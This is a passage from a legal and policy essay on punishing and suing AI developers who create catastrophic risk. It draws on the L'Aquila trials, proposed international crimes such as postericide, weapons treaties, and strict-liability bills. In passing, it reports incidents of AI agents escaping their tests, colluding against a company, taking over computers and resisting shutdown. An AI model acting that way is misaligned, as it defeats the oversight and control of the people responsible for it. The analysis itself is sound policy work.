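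Stopping someone from creating a risk is different from blaming him for it. A health officer can quarantine a traveller who has a 2 per cent chance of carrying a deadly virus. The traveller has done nothing wrong, and the quarantine is not a punishment. If he breaks quarantine to go to a wedding, he has done something wrong even if he turns out to be healthy, because he risked the other guests' lives after the authorities had told him not to. A developer who defied a ban on superintelligence would be in a similar position. A court could blame him without deciding whether his system would have killed anyone.

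That argument has limits. Husak notes that punishment is hardest to justify as deserved when an act is wrong mainly because the law forbids it. The traveller's 2 per cent is also based on data about infections, and a ban based on little more than fear would have less moral authority. A developer who sincerely believed that the ban was letting patients die would resemble a conscientious objector, whom a court might convict but treat more leniently than someone who broke the law for money.

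### The L'Aquila earthquake trials

Courts in Italy have had to decide when a mistaken judgment of risk is a crime. Small earthquakes shook the town of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. After one of magnitude 4.1 on 30 March, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of the government's expert commission on major risks. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, those present reportedly concluded that the tremors did not make a major earthquake more likely. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

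In October 2012 a judge found seven people who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter. Six were scientists and engineers, and the seventh was Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head. The judge sentenced each of them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested.

In *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Scotti explains from the judgment that the judge convicted the defendants because they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people without good grounds. Many scientists thought the court had punished their colleagues for failing to predict the earthquake, but the judge accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes. For the same reason, the defendants could not have known that there wouldn't be one.

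He also examined causation separately for each victim. Relatives described how each victim had behaved during earlier tremors and whether the reassurance had persuaded that person to stay indoors. He did not hold the defendants responsible for the death of an elderly woman who always slept near her door during tremors, because her roof collapsed too quickly for any warning to have saved her.

In November 2014 appeal judges cleared the six scientists and engineers and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others. A year later (on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*), Italy's highest court made the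 six acquittals final and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey had told Physics World that the appeal result seemed appropriate. She said the scientists' analysis was technically correct, whereas De Bernardinis had made the public statements that played down the risk.

The final result of the L'Aquila earthquake case suggests that, for AI, an honest mistake about risk should not be a crime, but unfounded public reassurance sometimes can be. A researcher who estimates a 1 per cent chance of disaster and publishes her reasoning has done nothing to deserve prison, even if the true figure was 30 per cent. An executive who tells the public that a system is safe, after his own staff have told him that nobody knows, is closer to De Bernardinis, the official convicted over his reassurances to residents before the earthquake.

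Someone correcting a false alarm can easily give false reassurance. *Distributing epistemic and practical risks* notes that, when a retired technician was making his own earthquake prediction, the Italian scientists were right to say that nobody could predict a large earthquake from such tremors. Someone who rebuts an exaggerated claim about AI should avoid implying there is no danger.

Disagreement among experts makes a developer less blameworthy for believing that his system is safe, but it does not excuse being certain. If a third of the well-informed people in his field think the system could kill everyone, he knows that he might be wrong, and he has to justify going ahead anyway. He also has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than the L'Aquila scientists, who did not cause the earthquake, because he creates the danger he is judging and usually profits from it.

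The trials also show a drawback of punishing bad judgments. Commentators quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that the threat of prosecution might discourage experts from advising governments. The same threat might lead cautious AI experts to refuse to assess a system's safety, or to protect themselves by calling every system dangerous.

### Permissible risk and new endangerment offences

Cars kill many people every year, but nobody prosecutes a manufacturer merely for selling them. European lawyers explain this through the doctrine of permissible risk. According to Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, the law allows some useful activities even though they remain slightly dangerous when people take every required precaution. Someone who takes those precautions is not guilty if harm follows, and the victim has to accept that nobody will be convicted.

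Developers have this permission on the condition that they keep up with the best available safety methods, and they may also have to keep monitoring a product after selling it. Legislators should reconsider the permission if the precautions turn out to be untrustworthy. Sachoulidou worries that companies that help to draft the safety standards may care more about keeping costs down than about safety.

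The doctrine suits a medical chatbot or a self-driving car quite well, because regulators can count the accidents, compare them with the benefits and withdraw permission if the results are bad. They cannot do this with a system whose first serious accident might leave no chance to respond. The doctrine also assumes that precautions remove most of the danger. With superintelligence, most of the danger might remain even after every known precaution.

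As an alternative, Sachoulidou considers a new endangerment offence, such as releasing a system that has unlimited capacity to learn but lacks sufficient safeguards. This would spare prosecutors the problem of many hands, but it might discourage the very learning abilities that make AI systems useful, and legislators might criminalise too much. Most European Union countries also produce little AI and may lack the expertise to write the offence well. She still prefers regulation to inaction, but thinks legislators need to understand the industry before they create new crimes.

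Under both approaches, a court can't decide whether safeguards were "sufficient" without knowing how much remaining danger is acceptable. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no one can yet make a similar estimate for an AI system that might deceive its makers.

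### What an engineer, a chief executive and an investor deserve

No punishment could be proportionate to the deaths of all eight billion people, because a single murder can already bring a life sentence, the usual maximum in countries without the death penalty. The sentence therefore has to be proportionate to the act of creating the risk.

Jareborg distinguishes between a penalty that fits what the offender did and one that fits the legislature's goal. Only the first concerns what the offender deserves, and judging it requires comparing one crime with another. The American bill's maximum of 20 years matches what its sponsors say is the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An AI developer generally wants a product, not a weapon, but may be endangering more people than someone who builds a nuclear weapon. Twenty years seems defensible for an executive who understood the danger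 and knowingly defied a ban, but much too harsh for one who misjudged whether his model had crossed a threshold.

Jareborg also argues that a court should not judge an offence by the combined harm of all such offences. Shoplifting causes enormous losses in total, but that does not make each theft a serious crime. By the same reasoning, one participant in the race to build superintelligence should not be held responsible for the danger that all the participants create.

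Suppose a company secretly builds a banned system. A 24-year-old engineer cleans the training data, knowing that the project is illegal. The chief executive orders the project, and an investor puts in $200 million after reading the plan.

The chief executive deserves the longest sentence because he could have stopped the project and chose not to. The engineer deserves some punishment for helping, perhaps a suspended sentence, even if the company would have replaced her within a week, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could easily have found another. She deserves considerably more if she falsified a safety test. The investor's guilt is harder to judge. If he invested on the condition that the company skip the tests, he is nearly as guilty as the chief executive. If he merely hoped for a profit and asked no questions after reading the plan, losing his stake and paying a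 heavy fine may be enough. Somebody whose pension fund bought shares without her knowledge deserves no punishment.

The first L'Aquila judge gave all seven defendants the same sentence. *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*, published by Science in the net, criticised this for failing to distinguish their responsibilities. The appeal court did distinguish them, but the prosecutor complained that this put all the blame on De Bernardinis and his department. According to Rosen (2014), a wiretap recorded De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, describing the commission's meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. A court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016. An AI company's head of communications could similarly take the blame for a strategy that someone more senior chose.

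### Condemning developers instead of fining them

When a court convicts a company for an illegal training run, it declares that the company had no right to endanger everyone, at any price. A fine alone, even one large enough to make the run unprofitable, would suggest that a company with enough money could buy that right.

Husak thinks criminal punishment condemns people more forcibly than any other formal procedure in a modern liberal society. If he is right, a regulator's fine might prevent just as many illegal training runs as criminal punishment and still be inadequate, because it would not publicly condemn the people responsible as wrongdoers.

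Jareborg complains that legislators increasingly create crimes to make it publicly clear that something is unacceptable, without asking whether it is fair to use punishment for that purpose. He thinks this corrupts the justice system. His objection is strong when the state punishes someone mainly to educate other people, but weaker when the person deserves the condemnation anyway. One test is whether the sentence would still be fair if nobody heard about it. The sentence of a chief executive who knowingly broke a ban would probably pass, but that of a junior engineer who received ten years so that the headlines would frighten her colleagues would not.

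Condemnation also works better when most people agree that the conduct is wrong. Many people regard AI developers as benefactors, and Jareborg warns that criminalizing conduct when public opinion is plainly opposed can weaken respect for the law. Legislators could start by criminalizing conduct that few people would defend, such as lying to a safety inspector.

### The loss of research freedom

Researchers have a strong claim to choose what they study. Nobody knows in advance which work will prove valuable, and officials who can forbid dangerous research may be tempted to forbid merely unwelcome research too. To protect this freedom, Magata wants legislators to punish the narrowest range of conduct that keeps the law effective.

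Freedom of research has never included a right to endanger other people. A chemist may not make nerve gas in her garage, even out of curiosity. She can still publish a paper criticising the ban, and an AI researcher should be just as free to criticise restrictions on AI. A law that forbids developing or possessing a model because of what it might lead to is a more serious loss of freedom, since it affects people whose own work harms nobody.

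Slabe says that a responsible lab would have little to worry about. This is more convincing for the offence he proposes, which allows a defence of reasonable precautions, than for a ban, under which even a careful lab would have to give up the forbidden project. Opponents of the American bill are therefore right that a ban has a real downside, although it is smaller if narrower systems, such as programs that predict protein shapes, can provide many of the same benefits.

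A ban could also obstruct safety research. A researcher who wants to learn how to detect deceptive models may need to train one. A law against possessing such a model would expose her to prosecution along with the people she is trying to protect others from, unless it let her apply for permission to keep the model in a secure laboratory.

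## Foreign developers, international crimes and earlier bans on dangerous technologies

A researcher who can't get permission to keep a dangerous model could take it to a country that doesn't require it. Her employer could move too, and rivals already based there would carry on. In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, the Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel call it inevitable that whatever can be done with AI "will be done by someone somewhere in the world". If they are right, a national ban on building superintelligence would change only where people build it.

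### What a state can reach beyond its borders

Police can't make arrests in another country without its consent, but a criminal law can apply to what people do there. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* apply to "any person, inside or outside of the United States", and they cover offences that Americans commit abroad. If Congress gave a ban on superintelligence the same reach, an American engineer who moved to Dubai to build it would risk arrest whenever she came home. Prosecutors do use such laws. In 2022 a New York court sentenced Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, to more than five years in prison for conspiring to help North Korea evade sanctions, after he spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. But many researchers at American companies are foreign citizens, who could go home and work there.

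Funding for foreign developers is easier to stop than the developers themselves. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders and Casar pause. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, although Americans may lawfully fund the same work at home.

Advanced chips are harder to replace, because a few companies design and make nearly all of them and American export controls cover much of the trade. Smuggling is still a serious problem. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, they would together perform 10^25 operations in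 about 54 days. This one network could have supplied a project large enough to break the proposed American pause, although the leading developers use hundreds of thousands of chips.

A national ban has far more effect before a model is trained than after, because a finished model is much easier to move abroad than a data centre. A large data centre takes a year or more to build and can use as much electricity as a city, so a developer can't move one abroad unnoticed. Legislators can also stop new ones from being built. Sanders introduced a bill to do this in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). A finished model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

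Extradition treaties usually apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries. Britain would probably not send a developer to the United States for breaking a ban that had no British equivalent. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that would create an equivalent. It would ban AI systems able to neutralise or circumvent human authorities, and punish violations with fines or imprisonment. But private members' bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Helping with an extradition can also provoke retaliation. After Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018, China detained two Canadians for nearly three years.

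A state can also refuse to let a company profit at home from unlawful work abroad. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, calls the opportunity to profit this way the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". He doubts that countries could close it alone, because none can review a company's work everywhere it operates.

A national ban would therefore do more than move development abroad, but its benefit depends on how close foreign rivals are. If the closest rival were eight months behind, a ban that stopped all American companies but no others would delay superintelligence by about eight months. The delay would be longer if the rival had been copying American models, and shorter if foreign governments responded by spending more. Sanders and Casar seem to accept that a national ban is not enough, since their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls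 to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

### When the government is the developer

A government that wants a dangerous technology for itself can exempt its staff from the ban. The American prohibition on atomic weapons has an exception for the federal government's programme, and the U.S. Code section *Use of weapons of mass destruction* applies only to someone who acts "without lawful authority".

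The Sanders and Casar bill would bind every "person or entity", according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so Congress should name federal agencies if it wants to stop the Pentagon from building superintelligence. Even then, the prosecutors would work for a president who could pardon anyone they convicted.

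The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest historical example of a state secretly breaking a ban it had signed. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires its members to prohibit such weapons on their territory. It then expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too, and the convention had no inspectors who could have disproved this.

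In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Nobody went to prison for it, and a Soviet prosecutor would have had to charge people for carrying out his own government's orders.

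A secret government AI project would raise the same problem. The government running it would be unwilling to enforce any law its staff broke, and other countries might learn of the project only from a defector.

### A crime of endangering humanity

International criminal law can, in principle, reach officials whose own governments protect them. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime, postericide. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity", so a person could commit it without causing any deaths.

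McKinnon's test for "near extinction" is whether an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that, if it continued, would quickly reduce the population towards zero or kill everyone in a short time. No particular number of survivors counts as near extinction, because a small population could be safe if its conditions of life were reliable, and eight billion people would be close to extinction if something were about to kill them all. Someone commits postericide by doing the kind of thing that starts an extinction mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

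In one of McKinnon's scenarios, a fossil fuel company develops a way to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. No regulator is equipped to oversee the research. Governments later pay the company to use the technique, but within 50 years the company collapses in a financial crash and the cooling stops. Global warming then rises rapidly to 7°C or more. McKinnon claims only that people already have opportunities to commit the crime, not that anyone in the scenario is guilty of it.

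She bases her case on human security rather than on the loss of future generations or of human knowledge, because she doubts that international criminal law extends to such losses. People whose states and food supplies are collapsing can't rely on any of their rights, and international criminal law already protects people against comparable harm. The crime she proposes is therefore narrower than the one Magata wants. It would not cover a case where an AI system took permanent control but kept everyone alive and healthy, because people would have lost their autonomy without being near extinction.

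Postericide would not count as an international crime under the philosopher Larry May's theory, which generally requires such crimes to target people as members of a group smaller than humanity. McKinnon rejects this condition, and she seems right to, since it would let a court try someone for attacking one nation but not for endangering all of them.

### A frontier developer accused of postericide

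Suppose a chief executive tells his board that a proposed system, which would design its own successors, has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. He then orders the company to train it.

The prosecutor would not have to prove that this system could cause extinction. McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving, where the prosecutor only has to prove that the driver was over the limit. Legislators can set that limit using data on how often drunk drivers kill people. No such data exist for self-improving AI, so the drafters would have to define the forbidden conduct some other way, for example as training a self-improving system without a tested means of stopping it. Lawyers would argue about that definition as they do about the one in the American bill.

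The defence's best argument is that AI may not meet McKinnon's own test for when a danger is serious enough. She follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks people can ignore the exact probability of a massive loss if preventing it is affordable, the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are accumulating. But she classes AI among dangers that are less well understood than nuclear war or climate change. The incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped from their tests and worked together against an outside company, would help the prosecutor, but the remaining steps to extinction are still theoretical.

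The executive clearly knew of the danger. But McKinnon describes a reckless person as someone who is also conscious that the danger is impermissible. The executive could reply that he sincerely thought it was justified, because the system might cure cancer or because a less careful rival would have built it first. The Model Penal Code usually leaves the jury to decide whether a risk was justified. A treaty should do the same, because otherwise the defendants most convinced that they were right would be the hardest to convict.

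International courts try individuals, so the prosecutor would also have to connect him to his company's actions. That is easy here because he gave the order. It would be harder if a dozen executives had each approved part of the plan. McKinnon leaves such questions to later work.

The charge would probably fail on today's evidence. It would be much more likely to succeed against an executive who ordered a larger system after their last one had taken over other people's computers and resisted shutdown.

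McKinnon herself doubts whether states should adopt the crime now. Rich and powerful people might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, which could increase the danger. A controversial new crime might also weaken already fragile international courts.

### Omnicide and ecocide

Other supporters of a new international crime would criminalize omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Omnicide differs from genocide, which requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. They consider the new crime urgent because new technologies could let many governments and private groups attempt omnicide.

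A cult that designed a pathogen to kill everyone would be guilty of attempting omnicide, but a developer who hoped to cure cancer would not. No court could try anyone for a completed omnicide, so the crime would matter only for attempts and preparation. Many countries already punish those when they involve biological weapons. Making omnicide an international crime would mainly help by allowing others to prosecute the cult if its own government refused.

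The proposed crime of ecocide is worded better for dangers that nobody intends. In 2021 a panel of international lawyers defined it as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Mackintosh, the panel's deputy co-chair, explains its choices in *200 Words to Save the Planet*.

"Unlawful" can refer to national law, because international environmental law contains few firm prohibitions. "Wanton" covers acts that no law forbids but that show reckless disregard for damage clearly excessive in relation to the expected benefits. In an AI version, a company that trained a model without the licence its own country required would be acting unlawfully, and one that moved to a country with no licensing law could still be acting wantonly.

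As with postericide, the damage does not have to occur. McKinnon thinks international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, but Mackintosh appears to be right that other international crimes have this feature. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a war crime to carry out certain experiments that "seriously endanger" a prisoner's health, even if the prisoner recovers.

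The knowledge requirement would severely limit an AI version. A chief executive who estimates a 10 per cent chance of extinction might know of a "substantial likelihood", but one who estimates 1 in 10,000 would not, and is more likely to go ahead. Because harm must be compared with expected benefits, the defence could also cite developers' claims that the benefits will be enormous.

The effort to make ecocide an international crime has made slow progress. Mackintosh noted that states took seven years to activate the crime of aggression after agreeing on its text. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed an ecocide amendment in 2024.

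### Lessons from the International Criminal Court

Pearce recommends studying the International Criminal Court because most AI developers are private companies. The agencies that check compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons treaties deal mainly with governments, while the Court enforces international obligations against individuals. He does not suggest copying the Court exactly.

He would keep its principle of complementarity, under which the Court acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute properly. An American company would normally face American prosecutors, and an international body would step in only if those prosecutors were protecting the company. This fits with Mamak's case for starting with national law.

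He also points to the Court's detailed rules requiring members to cooperate. If a company had its headquarters in Delaware, trained its model in Norway and employed its engineers in Toronto, investigators would need financial documents from the United States, computer records from Norway and witnesses from Canada. A treaty that made the training run illegal but didn't require all three countries to help would be hard to enforce.

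The Court's experience shows that such rules depend on governments to enforce them. Mongolia, a member of the Court, did not arrest President Putin when he visited in 2024, despite the Court's warrant for him. Philippine police arrested their country's former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in 2025 and sent him to The Hague, after his successor's government had fallen out with his family.

The Court can't try companies, which Pearce regards as a drawback because companies are likely to be the main subject of AI rules. An AI treaty would need penalties for them as well. The European Union's AI Act, which he considers the closest existing model, allows fines of up to €35 million for prohibited systems, or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

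A larger problem is that China, Russia and the United States have not joined the Court, as Castel and Castel point out. The United Nations Security Council can refer a case to the Court without the consent of the country involved, but any of these three can veto a referral. A new crime would bind member countries only if they accepted the amendment that created it. Pearce thinks states are unlikely to agree to let an international criminal court deal with dangerous AI.

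An international moratorium has some political support. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led a House of Lords debate on one in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It derives this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when harm may be irreversible. Lawyers disagree about how far that principle binds states. Even if this duty exists, it would fall on governments, and developers could not be imprisoned for a government's failure to regulate.

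### Chemical weapons

In 1994 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police later found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, but making it was not in itself a crime in Japan. In March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The Japanese parliament banned the manufacture of sarin the following month.

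The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, requires every member to make chemical weapons activities a crime before an attack happens. The offences must cover people and companies on its territory and its own nationals abroad. Inspectors visit chemical plants to check what governments have declared. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

In 2018 Russian agents used Novichok, an undeclared nerve agent, against a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury. The British authorities identified three suspects, largely from security cameras and travel records, and charged them with offences including conspiracy to murder. None has stood trial, because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

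National offences written to carry out a treaty can also be too broad. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman slightly burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the chemical weapons treaty. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault. Prosecutors could likewise be tempted to use a broad ban on dangerous AI in cases that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

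### Whether 20 years resembles the penalty for nuclear weapons

The sponsors of the American bill say its maximum sentence is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* and *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* only partly support this comparison.

| Offence | Required state of mind | Prison sentence |
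|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Dealing in nuclear material, or running a nuclear facility, without authorisation | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years |
| The same, to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Wilfulness and that intention | Up to life |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
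| Breaking the proposed ban on superintelligence | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The AI bill's 20-year maximum sentence matches the penalty for helping a "foreign terrorist power", which the U.S. Code defines as a designated terrorist organisation or state sponsor of terrorism. Building an atomic weapon, the crime to which the bill's sponsors compare the AI offence, carries a minimum sentence of 25 years.

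A company that trains a large model without permission is more like someone who runs a nuclear reactor without a licence, who faces at most 10 years in prison and only for a wilful violation. Congress could follow the nuclear laws more closely by setting a lower maximum sentence for unauthorised training than for knowingly building superintelligence.

Actual sentences can be much lower than these figures. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons. The supposed Venezuelan official he dealt with was an undercover FBI agent. Prosecutors charged him with trying to take part in developing an atomic weapon, but he pleaded guilty to lesser offences and was sentenced in 2015 to five years in prison.

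American law on biological weapons offers a more useful idea for AI. Since 1990, anyone who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon has faced up to life imprisonment. Two members of a Minnesota militia were the first people convicted under this law, in 1995, after the wife of one of them took their ricin to the sheriff. Proving that somebody means to use an agent as a weapon can be difficult, so in 2001 Congress added an offence, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, of possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. An AI law could punish people who keep a model with dangerous abilities and can't show a legitimate reason for having it.

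### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. *MIT Technology Review* had just exposed the project after finding documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had known about his plans and not stopped him.

Chinese guidelines forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors instead charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). His colleagues received shorter sentences. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

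He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research on gene editing. The only gene-edited baby publicly announced since his conviction is a third child from his own project. His imprisonment may have deterred others, but almost the whole profession had also condemned the work, and it offered little profit because doctors can prevent HIV infection by much safer means. The case shows that a country competing for scientific prestige will sometimes imprison one of its own researchers, at least when his work embarrasses the country.

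### Where AI differs

Outsiders can see a large AI data centre and measure its electricity use, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A chemist can identify sarin from a small sample, but no equivalent test exists for superintelligence. Inspectors would have to rely on the operator's records and trust that nobody had altered them.

The materials are also different. Highly enriched uranium is rare and has few civilian uses, whereas manufacturers sell AI chips by the million. Castel and Castel worried that almost any engineer with a personal computer could work in secret for a government. Nobody can currently build the largest models that way, so it is reasonable to control chips, but better training methods could make it possible. A thief can also make many copies of a stolen model, which is impossible with uranium.

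Commercial value may be the hardest difference to overcome. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because it earned nothing from nerve gas and wanted to protect its legitimate trade. AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in increasingly capable systems and expect the same model to have both the dangerous abilities and the profitable ones. Castel and Castel think the United States, China and Russia would reject a ban because they want the economic advantages of superintelligence.

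The history of weapons treaties supports their prediction. Most governments gave up chemical weapons, which had limited military use, but the major powers kept their nuclear weapons. A government that valued superintelligence as highly as nuclear weapons would be unlikely to give it up unless it could check that its rivals had done the same.

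## Criminal law compared with civil liability, regulation and technical safety measures

A government that won't give up superintelligence can still try to make the developers more careful without threatening them with prison. It can let injured people sue, send officials to inspect and fine companies, and require developers to build safeguards into their systems. Criminal penalties are worth adding only if they do something these tools do badly or not at all.

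### Suing developers for the harm they cause

Tort law, the branch of civil law under which people sue over injuries and damage, already applies to AI companies. A company normally has to pay only if it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers who ask their company's model to write a computer worm as a test. If the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines, the company may well be liable. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was similar but did far less damage.

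Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for a stricter rule in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He says courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then face strict civil liability, as people who store explosives in a town do, and would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. He reasons that much of the danger from an AI system falls on people who neither make nor buy it, so its price doesn't reflect that danger. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would weigh it like any other cost.

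Weil thinks the main advantage of liability over regulation is that officials don't need to know how to make a system safe. Liability leaves that problem to the developers, who employ most of the experts. If a company thinks that releasing a model now carries a one in a million chance of extinction, he wants the company to wait six months for better safety tools, even if no rule requires it.

Judges may not adopt his rule. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that courts are reluctant to call new activities abnormally dangerous and usually refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. Strict liability can also discourage useful products. Suppose a medical model would bring patients $5 billion in benefits and its developer $500 million in profit, but would cause $1 billion of harm even with every reasonable precaution. A strictly liable developer would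 not release the model, even though releasing it would leave people better off overall. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would release it, and the injured patients would get no compensation.

Either way, a victim has to show that the developer's model caused the harm. If a hacker steals someone's bank password, that person may never learn that AI was involved.

### Damages for a catastrophe that nearly happened

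Nobody can sue after human extinction, and no company could pay for a million deaths. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay damages for these risks earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. The victim would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for having risked a catastrophe.

He gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. With eight billion people alive, the first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would put the expected harm at $81 billion.

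Almost all of that figure comes from the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If the defence's expert persuades the jury that the chance was 1 in a billion, the total falls to about $1.1 billion. Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, but thinks developers will still have the right incentive if those mistakes aren't biased in one direction. He also expects juries to learn from the failure itself, because how a system went wrong is evidence of how dangerous it was. He would ask what the developer should have believed when it released the system, not what the worldwide risk from AI is.

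Weil would impose the largest punitive damages where the precautions that could have prevented the actual harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. An AI agent that escapes from a test and steals data would be a good candidate, but a self-driving car that misreads a road sign would not, because better sign recognition does little to prevent extinction.

American law would have to change for this plan to work. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If an escaped agent caused $10 million of damage, the punitive award would usually have to stay below $100 million. The plan also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. If only one in ten of these systems caused an accident that led to a lawsuit, each award would have to be $810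 billion for developers to pay an average of $81 billion per system, and few companies could pay that.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Legislators could impose strict liability themselves instead of waiting for judges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a bill for them to copy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following in a single event or over 12 months:

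- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- serious injury to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims could sue individually or as a group, and a state's attorney general could seek civil penalties. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

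A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own". It also could not use contracts to shift the cost to the smaller companies that use its models, as the Institute says developers do now. If it published a model's weights, it would be liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions. A company whose safeguards someone could remove for $300 would therefore have trouble avoiding liability by blaming the person who removed them.

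The Institute's main argument for strict liability is that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. This argument is persuasive. The bill leaves existing negligence claims in place for smaller accidents. In the earlier example, where escaped agents shut down a hospital group's computers and four patients died, the deaths would be far below the threshold, but the shutdown might count as disruption of critical infrastructure. Because of its thresholds, the bill doesn't address near misses, which Weil cares about most. Strict liability also can't make a company pay money it doesn't have, and the Institute itself describes failures too large for any insurer to cover.

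### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets, and its next system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm.

expected harm = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

expected liability = 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is 5 per cent of the expected harm. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning a larger award would give it no further reason to be careful. If the harm were $20 trillion, its expected liability would still be $0.5 billion.

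This affects what the company spends on safety. If it could halve the risk for $2 billion, doing so would be worth $5 billion to society but would save the company only $250 million in expected liability, so a company that cared only about money would not do it. The gap exists only for harms that exceed what the company is worth. If the worst outcome were $100 billion of damage, the company would expect to pay for all of it. Even the 5 per cent may be too high, because much of a developer's value depends on the market's confidence in its models, which would disappear after a catastrophe, before the victims could collect.

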